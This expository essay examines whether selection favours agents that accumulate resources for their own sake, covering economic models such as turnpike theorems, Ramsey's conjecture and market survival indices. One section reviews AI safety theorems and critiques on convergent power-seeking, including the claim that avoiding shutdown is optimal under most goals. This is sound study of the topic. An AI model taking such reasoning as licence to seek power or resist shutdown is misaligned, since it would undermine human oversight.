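Radner's model is a closed economy, so all its inputs come from its own earlier output. It has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the outputs however large the economy gets. The planner cares only about the final stocks. The proof also requires that the planner can get onto the fastest-growing path from the starting stocks, and can turn the goods on that path into final stocks the planner values. Finally, any mix of goods that differs noticeably from the mix on the path must grow more slowly by at least some fixed percentage.

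To compare different mixes we need prices. The fastest-growing path comes with a set of prices at which the total value of the goods on it grows by a factor g each period, and no other use of the goods does better. Suppose an economy loses at least a fraction d of its value, relative to this growth, in every period it spends away from the path. If a plan runs for N periods and spends k of them away from the path, the final value of its goods is at most

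V × g^N × (1 − d)^k

where V is the starting value. The planner could instead get onto the path quickly, stay there, and convert everything at the end. Getting on and off would use up part of the total, but the fraction lost would be no larger for a plan of 10,000 periods than for a plan of 100. If this simple plan achieves at least a fraction c of the best conceivable result, then a plan for which (1 − d)^k is less than c cannot be the best one.

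For example, suppose d is 2 percent and c is one half. Since 0.98^35 is slightly less than one half, no best plan spends more than 34 periods away from the path. Two planners with different final goals could be on noticeably different paths for at most 68 periods, even in a plan of 10,000 periods.

This theorem also covers a pure accumulator that wants the largest possible stock on a certain date, so the same calculation limits how far an instrumental accumulator can fall behind it. If a plan finishes with at least half of the best possible result, then at every earlier date its goods must have been worth at least half as much as those of the fastest-growing economy, because it could not have made up a larger gap later. By contrast, under the share equation, a spender who uses up 1 percent a year has less than half as much as a pure accumulator after 69 years and keeps falling further behind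 without limit.

Radner's theorem limits how many periods the best plan can spend away from the path, but not when those periods occur. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) describes the usual pattern, in which the best plan approaches the path early, stays close to it for most of the time, and leaves it only in the final periods. The economist Panek proved a stricter version for an economy whose technology changes with investment. Once the best plan reaches the fastest path, it stays exactly on it, except perhaps in the last period.

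### How far the result extends

The theorem assumes that the planners postpone all their spending. A farmer who wants bread every season starts milling after the first harvest and falls behind, as the share equation predicts. Other turnpike theorems cover planners who value consumption along the way, and they typically show that economies with the same goal but different starting points approach the same path. That path depends on what the planner values, so these theorems give little reason to expect agents with different goals to behave alike.

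Even a limited number of periods can add up to a long time. A civilization that wants a monument requiring a thousand years to build must leave the path of accumulation a thousand years before the end. A market can shorten this time, since a farmer who can sell corn and buy bread can keep planting for all 30 seasons. But if most farmers want bread on the same day, its price will be so high that some would do better to start milling early.

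Radner's economy also never runs short of resources it cannot produce, such as land. In *Turnpike Theory*, McKenzie (1976) proved turnpike theorems for economies whose possibilities change over time, without assuming that balanced growth is ever the best plan. But McKenzie's model has no uncertainty, and uncertainty gives agents another way to differ.

*Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (2011) deals with investors who face uncertain returns and care only about their wealth on a distant date. One would risk the same fraction of her wealth on a given bet however rich she became. The other's attitude to risk varies with wealth but approaches hers as wealth gets very large. As the final date moves further away, their wealth follows nearly the same path. Investors who would still disagree about risk when very rich need not converge in this way.

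Convergence can also take a long time. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) finds that investors' portfolios converge faster when interest rates are higher. At low rates, one of its three numerical cases converges only over a very long horizon, while the other two still do so reasonably fast.

### Models of agents whose goals are unknown

Turnpike theorems apply to agents that want goods an economy can produce. AI safety researchers have assumed much less about agents' goals and tried to show that the agents would still gather resources.

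Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, also assume that only the final state counts. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions, and it may care about some regions and not others. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that may use some resources at first but eventually yields more than it used, like building solar panels. They prove that if the agent does not care about a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without that region's resources, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region a little, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than anything it could lose there.

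In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region that starts as 0000 but not about a neighboring four-bit region. It could burn two bits of its own region to flip the other two, but burning the neighboring region yields enough energy to flip all four. A pure accumulator that wanted only stored energy would burn the neighboring region too. The two agents would differ only in how they treat the first region, which the pure accumulator would also burn.

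These theorems assume that the agent always finds the best strategy and stands outside the universe it acts on. The model can include rivals only if the agent can predict how they will respond. The theorems therefore show that agents with different goals can need the same resources, but they don't model competition between those agents.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, mention turnpike theory as a forerunner and do not assume that goals depend on resources. They describe the world as a set of states connected by actions, and a goal as a reward for each state. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of everything a second action leads to, and the agent cannot reach either set in any other way. They prove that the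 first action is then optimal for at least as many goals as the second, where the goals counted are all those made by rearranging one assignment of rewards among the states.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that explains the theorems, gives a small example. An agent can take candy and keep it forever, or wait a turn and then choose between chocolate forever and a friend's hug forever. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that cares only about the next turn is equally likely to take the candy or wait. An agent that cares mainly about the distant future waits in two cases out of three, because two of the three lasting outcomes require waiting. Here patience makes agents with different goals behave more alike. The post adds that agents usually give up their options at some point, just as consumers earn money to spend it.

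In 2023 Alexander Turner, who wrote the post, added a note calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment", meaning the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of the role rewards play in training.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars but is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt might fail. Similarly, a hospital charity might have many uses for a gold mine but good reason not to prospect for one.

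Gallow then considers an agent with randomly chosen desires, which can include desires about how it spends its time. In a one-off choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, so if one action is to gather resources, the odds that it will do so are no better than even. In a series of choices, however, Gallow finds a bias toward keeping more choices open. For example, if the agent can take only one of ten prizes, offered one per day, and is equally likely to want any of them most, there is a 90 percent chance that it will turn down the first and wait.

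This bias does not always protect the agent's life or its resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and that faces the same choice again if it plays and survives. Other things being equal, the agent is more likely to play than to stop, because playing can lead to more choices.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the example of robbing a bank. The money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several final goals may likewise gather resources for some of them only in ways that respect its other goals.

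Thorstad also criticizes the way Turner and colleagues count goals. In their models, an agent that is shut down has no options left, so avoiding shutdown is best under most goals. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that going there is best under most goals. We could reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, but then we could no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states.

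Thorstad also doesn't think we learn much about an agent by shuffling its values. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have had them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier *What power seeking theorems do not show* by defending a narrower claim. Suppose that gaining a resource such as money or energy would improve an agent's odds of getting what it wanted, whatever that was. Tarsney proves that an agent with almost any final goals would then choose to gain the resource, and would give up at least a little to get it. But few real choices are this simple, because most actions that open up some possibilities also close off others.

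Agents with different goals can also need different kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another kind lets the agent make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can favor one outcome |
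|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
| To get one good outcome | 11% | 25% |

We can't say which power a randomly chosen agent is more likely to want without knowing which kind of goal is more common. Tarsney concludes that predictions based on power are most reliable for agents with a good chance of getting almost total control, which would serve nearly any goal. They are less reliable in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and can require an agent to give up other things it values, such as a quiet private life.

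Most of this criticism concerns how many agents would gather resources, but selection can favor the agents that do even if they are a minority. Suppose only one final goal in ten makes it worthwhile to gather resources as hard as a pure accumulator would. Agents with the other nine goals would lose share early, leaving pure accumulators and agents with the remaining goal. The criticism is therefore a reason to expect fewer kinds of goals to survive a long competition, but not to expect only pure accumulators to survive. The surviving goals would probably be ones that more resources always help to achieve and that put few limits on how an agent gets them.

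Tarsney's example implies a different difficulty, which is that agents may use the same wealth differently even while they are all still gathering it. An agent that mainly fears one disaster might buy protection against it, while an agent that hopes for one great success might gamble on it despite poor odds.

### When there is no last date

The two seasons of bread-making always come at the end of the farmers' plan, so a longer plan delays them, and if there is no final season, they never come.

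The philosopher John Pollock posed a simple version of this problem in 1983, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes it. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, and its owner must decide when to drink it. An owner who expects to die has to drink it before then. An immortal owner can always do better by waiting another year, so no year is the best one to drink it. But an immortal owner who always waits never drinks the wine, and would have done better to drink it on the first day.

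Impatience can keep the owner from waiting forever. If the wine gets 5 percent better each year, waiting is worthwhile only if the owner's discount factor is above 1/1.05, or about 0.952. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 drinks the wine at once, while an owner with 0.96 waits forever. A risk of losing the bottle has the same effect. If there is a 6 percent chance each year that it will break, even a perfectly patient owner should drink it immediately.

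Slowing growth can also end the wait, as it does for a civilization whose territory grows with the cube of time. If the wine's quality approached a maximum without ever reaching it, the owner could drink it at 99 percent of the maximum and lose very little. A fund that compounds at 5 percent forever never reaches a point where waiting longer would add little. Whatever year the trustees choose to build their hospitals, waiting another fifteen years would let them build about twice as many, if the price of a hospital stayed the same. Spending a little at a time does not help if they value a hospital equally in every century, because the argument for waiting applies to every dollar.

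*An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, by Barrett and Arntzenius, describes another case in which an endless series of sensible choices turns out badly. An agent that takes the greatest possible profit on each of infinitely many transactions ends up worse off than an agent that takes the least. Suppose that every day an agent can either take one new coin, or take three and return the oldest coin it holds. An agent that always takes three gains two coins a day instead of one, but it eventually returns every coin it takes, whereas an agent that always takes one keeps them all.

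The owner of the wine can avoid waiting forever by choosing a date and keeping to it, even though waiting will still look better when the date arrives. Philosophers call this resolute choice. The owner must accept a plan that is only good enough, since every date has a better one after it. An agent that cannot accept such a plan, and whose wealth keeps growing fast enough to outweigh impatience and risk, never spends anything. Like hospital trustees who wait for the competition to end, it keeps pace with a pure accumulator forever without achieving anything it values.

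## Patience and love of wealth in models of market selection

An owner who puts off all spending builds wealth as fast as a pure accumulator, but most owners spend something every year and still hope to keep their capital. Since the 1920s, economists have studied which owners end up with the wealth. In most of their models, patience determines who does, and a love of wealth matters because it can make an impatient owner save like a patient one.

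### The Ramsey conjecture

In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that if households differ in patience, the most patient will end up owning all the capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved this for the steady state of an economy in which households live forever, earn wages and may save but not borrow.

The proof depends on the return at which a household keeps its capital constant. A household with a discount factor of 0.95 gives up a dollar of consumption today only if it gets back at least 1/0.95 dollars, or about $1.053, next year. It builds up capital when the return is above 5.3 percent and runs it down when the return is lower. For a household with a discount factor of 0.97, the threshold is 3.1 percent.

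Since both households earn the same return, they can't both keep their wealth constant. At a return of 4 percent, the patient household saves and the impatient one sells. As the patient household adds capital, each new machine earns less than the one before, and the return falls to 3.1 percent, at which point the patient household stops saving. The impatient household has nothing left to sell and lives on its wages.

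Both households want wealth only as a means to consumption. In the steady state, the patient household consumes all of its wages and interest every year, and it still wins because nobody else wants to hold capital at a 3.1 percent return. This doesn't contradict the share equation, because Becker's economy contains no accumulator that never stops saving. If one joined, its saving would push the return below 3.1 percent, and the patient household would start selling its capital too.

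Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that an economy of this kind reaches the steady state from any starting point if time is continuous. The most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time, rather than only approaching full ownership. If time moves in steps, such as years, the result can fail without further assumptions about technology or preferences, and *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* cites an example by Michael Stern.

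### How less patient households can keep some capital

*Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income* (Suen 2012) lists four other exceptions that economists have found. Progressive taxes can keep several households' wealth constant at once, because richer households earn a lower return after tax. Households large enough to notice that their own saving lowers the return may save less. The third exception is preferences in which patience varies, and the fourth is private information about changes in what a household wants.

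In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add newcomers who arrive with no wealth and whose interests the existing households ignore. The economy then settles into one of two patterns. Either the most patient households own everything, as Ramsey expected, or some of the others hold capital too. The second pattern probably arises because newcomers keep diluting the capital, which keeps the return above the level at which the most patient households would stop saving. If the return is high enough, less patient households save too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first pattern to the second.

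In these exceptions, patience usually still helps, but not enough for one group to end up with everything. *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018) analyzes an economy in which differences in patience produce a few very large fortunes. If everyone in that economy is equally patient, the large fortunes disappear.

Kreiner, Lassen and colleagues (2019) measured the patience of middle-aged Danes in experiments with real payments and compared the results with official records of their wealth. More patient people tended to be wealthier, and the association remained large after the researchers controlled for education, income, parental wealth and attitudes to risk.

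### The survival index

Unlike Becker's households, investors usually don't know what return they will earn, so they can also lose wealth by holding mistaken beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) combined patience and accuracy of beliefs in a single number, the survival index.

The traders in the model live forever and receive income in a single consumption good. They can trade contracts that each pay out if a particular event occurs. Every trader has a discount factor b, a belief about how likely each event is, and a payoff function u, which gives the satisfaction from each amount of consumption.

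Suppose Ann and Ben are the only traders. Each buys contracts for a given date and history of events until one more unit of consumption there is worth its price. Seen from today, that unit is worth b^t × p × u′(c), where t is the number of periods until then, p is the probability that the trader gave to the history, and u′(c) is the extra satisfaction from one more unit. Ann and Ben pay the same price, so it cancels when we divide Ann's condition by Ben's:

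u′(Ann's consumption) / u′(Ben's consumption) = K × (b_Ben / b_Ann)^t × (p_Ben / p_Ann)

Here each u′ comes from that trader's own payoff function, and K is a constant that depends on how rich they were at the start. Now take logarithms and divide by t. The contribution of K shrinks to zero. If events are independent, like coin tosses, the law of large numbers makes the average contribution of the beliefs settle down. The result approaches Ben's survival index minus Ann's, where

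survival index = log b − D

and D is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs. To calculate it, take each possible event, multiply its true probability by the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one, and add up the results. D is zero for a trader whose beliefs are right and positive for everyone else.

If Ben has the higher index, the ratio on the left side of the equation grows without limit. Ben can't consume more than the economy supplies, so one more unit always gives him at least some fixed amount of satisfaction. The ratio can therefore keep growing only if the satisfaction Ann would get from one more unit grows without limit, which means her consumption shrinks toward zero.

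The argument needs payoff functions in which more consumption is always better, each extra unit adds less than the last, and the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same correct beliefs and start with equal consumption, but Ann's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98. If the payoff functions meet these conditions, their shape affects only how fast Ann loses.

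| Years | Ann's share of consumption if u′ is 1/c | Ann's share of consumption if u′ is 1/c² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.00002% | 0.04% |

In the second case, satisfaction levels off sooner, so both traders care more about avoiding years of low consumption, and Ann gives up consumption more slowly. Payoff functions also determine how cautious a trader is about risk, so caution doesn't decide who survives in this kind of market either.

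Patience can make up for mistakes, up to a point. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a third trader, Cleo, joins the market.

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | D | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.95 | 60% | 0 | −0.051 |
| Ben | 0.98 | 50% | 0.020 | −0.040 |
| Cleo | 0.99 | 40% | 0.081 | −0.091 |

Ben outlasts both Ann, who is right about the coin, and Cleo, who is the most patient. If the total supply of goods is constant, the market odds eventually settle at his mistaken 50 percent, because only his beliefs still affect the price.

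In this model, two traders with the same discount factor and the same beliefs have the same index, so neither ever gains on the other, whatever each likes to consume. For example, a trader who wants hospitals and one who wants yachts can both stay in the market forever.

### Missing markets and growing economies

These results require complete markets, meaning that traders can bet on every event they disagree about. Blume and Easley give an example with incomplete markets, in which two equally patient traders can buy only one asset. The realist correctly expects it to double their money, while the optimist always expects it to triple. With the payoff functions in the example, the optimist therefore saves 50 percent more from the same wealth. The realist has half of their combined wealth at the first date, but only about 2.5 percent by the tenth. The realist would win if the two could bet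 against each other.

The optimist doesn't love wealth, but the mistake has much the same effect, because it leads the optimist to save more than a well-informed trader with the same goals would. In complete markets, the mistake also makes the optimist lose bets. Where traders can't make those bets, the extra saving can determine which trader survives.

The payoff function also matters again if the economy grows fast enough for long enough. Suppose a trader's payoff from consumption c is c^d / d, where d is below 1. If d is close to 1, an extra unit is worth almost as much to a rich trader as to a poor one. If d is well below zero, the trader is soon nearly satisfied. When total resources grow by a factor g each period, the survival index gains an extra term:

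log b − D + d × log g

With growth of 2 percent a year and correct beliefs, a trader with b = 0.97 and d = −1 has an index of −0.050. A less patient trader with b = 0.96 and d = 0.5 has a higher index, −0.031, and wins. The first trader loses because it expects to be nearly satisfied later and so sees little reason to save.

Selection in a growing economy thus favors goals that are hard to satisfy, which is different from favoring a love of wealth. Shulman's Eudaimonians might value the billionth happy life as much as the first, so their d would be close to 1. An equally patient person who wants only a comfortable house would have a much lower d and would lose ground to them. If the economy shrank, the trader with the lower d would have the advantage.

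### Whether to measure wealth or consumption

All of these traders value only consumption, and Blume and Easley define a trader as vanishing if its consumption shrinks to zero. By that definition, a pure accumulator that owned the entire economy would count as having vanished, because it never consumes anything.

The two measures can differ greatly even between ordinary traders. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and have the same beliefs and payoffs equal to the logarithm of consumption. Each then consumes a fraction 1 − b of wealth every year, where b is the trader's discount factor. One has a discount factor of 0.95 and consumes 5 percent a year, and the other has 0.999 and consumes 0.1 percent. At first the impatient trader consumes fifty times as much. Their consumption becomes equal after about 78 years, when the patient trader owns 98 percent of their combined wealth.

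Becker's impatient household, by contrast, owns no capital but goes on consuming its wages forever, so it survives by Blume and Easley's definition. The rule against borrowing protects it, because in a complete market it could sell its future wages to pay for consumption today, and its later consumption would fall toward zero.

Research on firms raises the same issue. Blume and Easley report that Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that choose dividends to maximize expected value for their owners. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Suppose a firm has a reserve of $10 million and each year gains $1 million with probability 0.6 or loses $1 million with probability 0.4. It is certain to fail eventually if its owners take out everything above $10 million, but it has a 98 percent chance of never failing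 if they take out nothing.

After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms could be ones that kept more of their earnings than their owners' interests required. If we count only firms, this is strong evidence that selection favors accumulators. But the owners of the failed firms had received dividends, which they could have spent or invested elsewhere, while the firms that never paid a dividend survived without giving their owners anything to spend.

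Wealth is a better measure than consumption of whether selection favors terminal accumulators, because it shows who controls resources. By that measure, a pure accumulator that bets according to the true odds (the Kelly rule) beats any agent that keeps consuming, as in Blume and Easley's work on saving rules. Consumption still matters to instrumental accumulators, because the hospital trustees fail by their own standards if they never build.

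### Adding a taste for wealth

In some economic models, households have a wealth preference, meaning they get satisfaction from holding wealth apart from what it buys. As Suen recounts, Heng-fu Zou interpreted this preference in 1994 as the "capitalist spirit", the pursuit of wealth as an end in itself. Other economists interpret it as a stand-in for the social status that wealth brings. Only the first interpretation describes a terminal accumulator, but the equations are the same for both.

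A household that saves a dollar now gets two benefits next year. It has the dollar and its return to spend, and it has the satisfaction of being richer. Let R be the gross return, so that R = 1.04 means 4 percent, and let m be the satisfaction from one more dollar of wealth divided by the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. In a steady state, where consumption is the same every year, the household is content to keep its wealth constant when

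1 = b × (R + m), or R = 1/b − m

Without a wealth preference, m is zero and the equation gives Becker's condition. With b = 0.95 and m = 0.02, the household is willing to hold its capital at a gross return of about 1.033 instead of 1.053. A household with no love of wealth would make the same decision at that return if its discount factor were about 0.968.

| Value of m for a household with b = 0.95 | Lowest return it accepts | Discount factor that would lead to the same choice |
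|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 0.950 |
| 0.01 | 4.3% | 0.959 |
| 0.02 | 3.3% | 0.968 |
| 0.04 | 1.3% | 0.988 |
| 0.053 | about 0% | about 1 |

A love of wealth therefore helps an agent that would otherwise be too impatient. It gives that agent no advantage over a rival whose patience leads it to save as much, and a slightly more patient rival would accept a lower return and outlast the agent that loves wealth.

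The last row of the table shows a limit to this equivalence. A discount factor below 1 always makes a household demand a positive return in a steady state, but m has no upper limit. With m above 0.053, the household would keep its wealth even at a slightly negative return. If accumulation drove returns below zero, ordinary savers would sell, and only agents that valued wealth itself would still want to own capital. Those agents would gain a larger share of an economy that had more capital than it could use well.

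The equivalence also makes it hard to infer why people save from how much they save. Suen takes his range of discount factors from an American study by Emily Lawrance, who estimated 0.966 for the poorest 5 percent of households by income and 0.992 for the richest 5 percent. Her estimates assume that nobody values wealth directly. If the rich households had a discount factor of 0.966 and an m of about 0.027, they would accept the same steady return as if they had a discount factor of 0.992 and didn't value wealth directly. The Danish experiments may have a similar problem, since a person who waits for a larger payment might want to spend it later or just like having more money.

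### Why the wealth does not all go to one household

So far m has been a fixed number, but in practice it probably depends on how rich the household is. Suen added a wealth preference to Becker's economy and proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the economy has a single steady growth path on which households of every type own some capital. More patient households own more of it.

This happens because m falls as a household becomes richer relative to what it consumes. In the simplest version of Suen's model, m equals a × consumption / wealth, where the constant a measures the strength of the wealth preference. An impatient household is content with a low return only if its m is large, as it is when the household has little wealth. As the household sells its capital, it values each remaining dollar more, until it stops selling.

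Suppose a is 0.02, the economy isn't growing, and the return settles at 2.5 percent. Two households earn the same wages and have discount factors of 0.95 and 0.97. By the equation above, m must be 0.0276 for the impatient household and 0.0059 for the patient one. The impatient household therefore holds capital worth about nine months' wages, and the patient one holds about five times as much. In Becker's economy, the patient household would own all the capital.

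In a simulation with a thousand groups of households and Lawrance's range of discount factors, Suen reproduced the concentration of wealth in the United States with only a weak preference for wealth. With the preference parameter a at about 0.018, the richest 1 percent owned 33.6 percent of the wealth, as in the American data. A stronger preference made wealth more equal. Everyone wanted to save more, so the return had to fall to keep capital steady relative to output, and the lower return discouraged saving most among the most patient households.

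This result is surprising because the share equation suggests that a love of wealth should concentrate ownership. But everyone in Suen's economy has the same taste for wealth, so we can't learn from the model how people with that taste would do against people without it. We can use the share equation to work out two such contests.

In the first case, both households have a discount factor of 0.95, but only one values wealth for its own sake. The other sells capital whenever the return is below 5.3 percent. The household that values wealth keeps saving at 5.3 percent, which pushes the return lower, and it ends up with all the capital. So when households are equally patient, selection favors the one that accumulates wealth for its own sake.

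In the second contest, the household without a wealth preference is slightly more patient, with a discount factor of 0.97. The return settles at 3.1 percent, where this household is willing to hold any amount of capital. With *a* at a moderate 0.02, the wealth lover wants capital worth about 95 percent of a year's wages. If the economy's capital is worth three years' output and two-thirds of output goes to wages, the wealth lover owns about a tenth of the capital and the more patient household owns the rest.

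The second result depends on the wealth lover caring less about each additional dollar as it gets richer. If every dollar of wealth gave it the same satisfaction, while extra consumption gave it less and less, it would eventually be rich enough to keep saving at returns too low for the patient household. It would then buy up the capital. A pure accumulator, which gets no satisfaction from consumption, is the extreme case. Suen's assumptions exclude both kinds of agent, so his result shows that a moderate love of wealth can coexist with other tastes but implies little about an unlimited one.

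### Tastes that parents pass on

Children may not want what their parents wanted. In *On the cultural transmission of preferences for social status*, Bisin and Verdier (1998) asked whether a taste for status would spread through a population or die out when parents can choose how hard they try to pass it on.

In their model, people with the taste want more of a status good when others have more of it. The good could be conspicuous consumption, education or savings. Everyone else ignores what others have. Parents want their children to share their own tastes, because they judge their children's lives by those tastes, but teaching takes effort. If the teaching fails, the child copies a randomly chosen adult. If q is the fraction of people who care about status, then in the next generation the fraction is

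q + q × (1 − q) × (T_status − T_other)

where each T is the chance that parents of that type succeed in teaching their own taste.

Parents in a small minority have good reason to try harder to pass on their taste, because a child who copies a random adult will almost certainly pick up the majority's. Suppose 10 percent of people care about status and their teaching succeeds half the time, while the majority's succeeds a tenth of the time. If children copy a random adult when the teaching fails, 13.6 percent of the next generation will care about status. People who don't care about status have the same advantage when they are rare. A population in which everyone or nobody cares about status is therefore unstable, and under some further conditions the population settles at one mixture.

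A taste for wealth might persist beside other tastes in the same way, even if it brought no advantage, and so might a taste for spending, even though it reduced a family's wealth. But the model tracks the share of people who have a taste, not the share of wealth they own, so those who care about status could remain at 30 percent of the population whether they owned almost nothing or almost everything. Bisin and Verdier also assume that the taste doesn't affect a child's economic prospects, which removes the kind of selection that drives Becker's result.

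They note that without this assumption, parents might teach a profitable taste that they don't share. *The Impact of Growth on the Transmission of Patience* (2022) models a related choice, how much effort parents put into teaching patience. It predicts that they will put in more when the economy is growing faster, and data on countries and individuals fit the prediction. Parents who want their children to be able to afford a good life might similarly raise them to love money, and some of those children might never spend it.

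## Behavior that separates the two types before either spends

A household that loves wealth and a slightly more patient household can make exactly the same saving decisions. But a terminal accumulator, which wants resources for their own sake, has reason to make some other choices differently from an instrumental accumulator, which wants them for a later purpose. These differences can appear long before the instrumental accumulator starts spending.

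Selection can't act on a visible difference between the agents if it doesn't affect how fast either one grows, but it can act on differences too small to measure.

### Bargains, useless resources and trusted allies

Suppose a contractor offers the hospital trustees a hospital at a tenth of the usual price, 75 years before they plan to build, on condition that they never sell it. A fund that wants only to grow would refuse at any price, because it could never get its money back. The trustees would probably refuse too, because at a 5 percent return a dollar grows to almost $39 in 75 years. If a hospital costs the same then and does as much good, they should accept only a price below 2.6 percent of the usual one. Ten years before the planned date, they should accept anything below about 61 percent.

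A bargain therefore separates the two funds only if it is extraordinary or comes late. Anyone could see the purchase, but spending 1 percent of the hospital fund on one bargain would leave it only 1 percent behind the other fund, so such offers would have to come often to have much effect.

An agent may also come across resources that don't serve its final goal. Suppose both funds could buy a stretch of desert that nobody will ever want to use or own. The hospital trustees would decline, and so would a terminal accumulator that counts dollars. A terminal accumulator that counts acres would buy the land and have less money left to invest. If the desert could help a rival, the hospital trustees would also have a reason to buy it. Distant galaxies may be an exception, since a civilization that wanted to stay connected would lose share by leaving them to others.

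The third case favors instrumental accumulators. Trustees who care only about hospitals don't mind who builds them. If another charity has the same goal and earns 6 percent a year, they should give it the whole fund and dissolve their board. After 75 years, the money would pay for about twice as many hospitals as it would have at 5 percent. A terminal accumulator that wants to be rich itself wouldn't give its money away. It could hire the better managers, but it would have to pay them and check that they weren't cheating. If this took 1 percent of the fund each year, it would cancel the gain.

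This advantage is visible only if we count the resources devoted to each goal rather than those each owner holds, since the board that gave its money away now has none. The trustees also need good reason to trust the other charity, because they could lose everything if the gift is a mistake.

### Having enough

If the trustees want only one hospital, they have no reason to take risks once they can pay for it. If they then move the fund from investments that earn 5 percent into bonds that earn 2 percent, after fifty years they will have less than a quarter as much as a rival that stayed at 5 percent, before either has spent anything. An observer who saw the bonds might take the trustees for cautious investors, but selection would act on the lower return whatever the reason for it.

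Many goals have no limit on the resources they can use, and some agents that want resources for their own sake do have a limit, like a miser who wants exactly a million dollars. But most people can consume only so much, so the behavior of the very rich may show whether they want wealth for something else. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll 2000) compared American survey data with simulated households that save only to pay for their own later consumption. The richest 1 percent owned far more, relative to their income, than the model predicted, even when the simulated households valued future consumption as much as present consumption.

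The simulated households also ran down their wealth in old age, but the richest real households showed no noticeable decline. A wish to provide for children doesn't seem to explain this. Among wealthy elderly people, 23 percent of those with children said they had spent more than their income that year, compared with essentially none of the childless, though the number of childless people was small.

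In Carroll's alternative model, households get satisfaction both from what they consume and from the wealth they keep. Suppose, with money in units of $100,000, that another unit of consumption is worth 1/c² to a household that consumes c, and another unit of wealth is worth 1/(w + 100) to a household that keeps w. The household consumes until these two values are equal, or until it has nothing left.

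| Lifetime resources | Amount consumed | Amount kept |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| $10 million | $1.4 million | $8.6 million |
| $100 million | $3.3 million | $96.7 million |

All three households have the same tastes, but only the richer two behave like accumulators, because their desire for more consumption is soon nearly satisfied while their desire for wealth fades much more slowly. Watching the poorest household would therefore tell us little about what it would do with a fortune.

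Carroll concludes that the rich either value wealth for its own sake or act as if they do because holding it gives them something else, such as power or status. If they want the power, they are acquiring wealth as a means, but unusually, they get what they want by keeping it. Selection would treat both types alike as long as holding wealth was enough to satisfy them.

### Why saving says little about motives

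Motives are hard to infer from saving partly because the same dollar can serve several purposes. In *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2002) simulated households that work and save from age 30 to 60 and may live to 90.

| What the household takes into account | Share of income saved from age 30 to 60 |
|---|---|
| It may die early or live to 90 | 10% |
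| It may also face medical bills and an uncertain later income | 14% |
| It also has a strong wish to leave money to heirs | 15.2% |

The wish to leave money adds little to a household's saving because the household was already saving for emergencies. If someone falls ill, the money pays for care, and if everyone stays healthy, it goes to the heirs. Dynan and colleagues conclude that economists can't divide a household's wealth into a part for emergencies and a part for heirs. This might also explain why, in a 1998 American survey, close to half of households thought it important to leave an inheritance, but only 8 percent gave their estate or their children as a reason for saving.

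Selection might still act on the difference. In the simulation, households that care about heirs reach 60 with about 9 percent more savings than those that don't. An economist could easily miss a gap of that size in one generation, but it could become large if it compounded over many.

Luck can also produce fortunes that seem to come from a love of wealth. Reiter (2004), in *Do the Rich Save Too Much?*, found two ways to explain the largest American fortunes. In one version of the model, rich households face very large investment risks, as people do when most of their money is in their own business, and some get extremely lucky. In the other, the risks are smaller but households value wealth directly. Both versions fit the data on the economy as a whole, and Reiter found it difficult to tell them apart.

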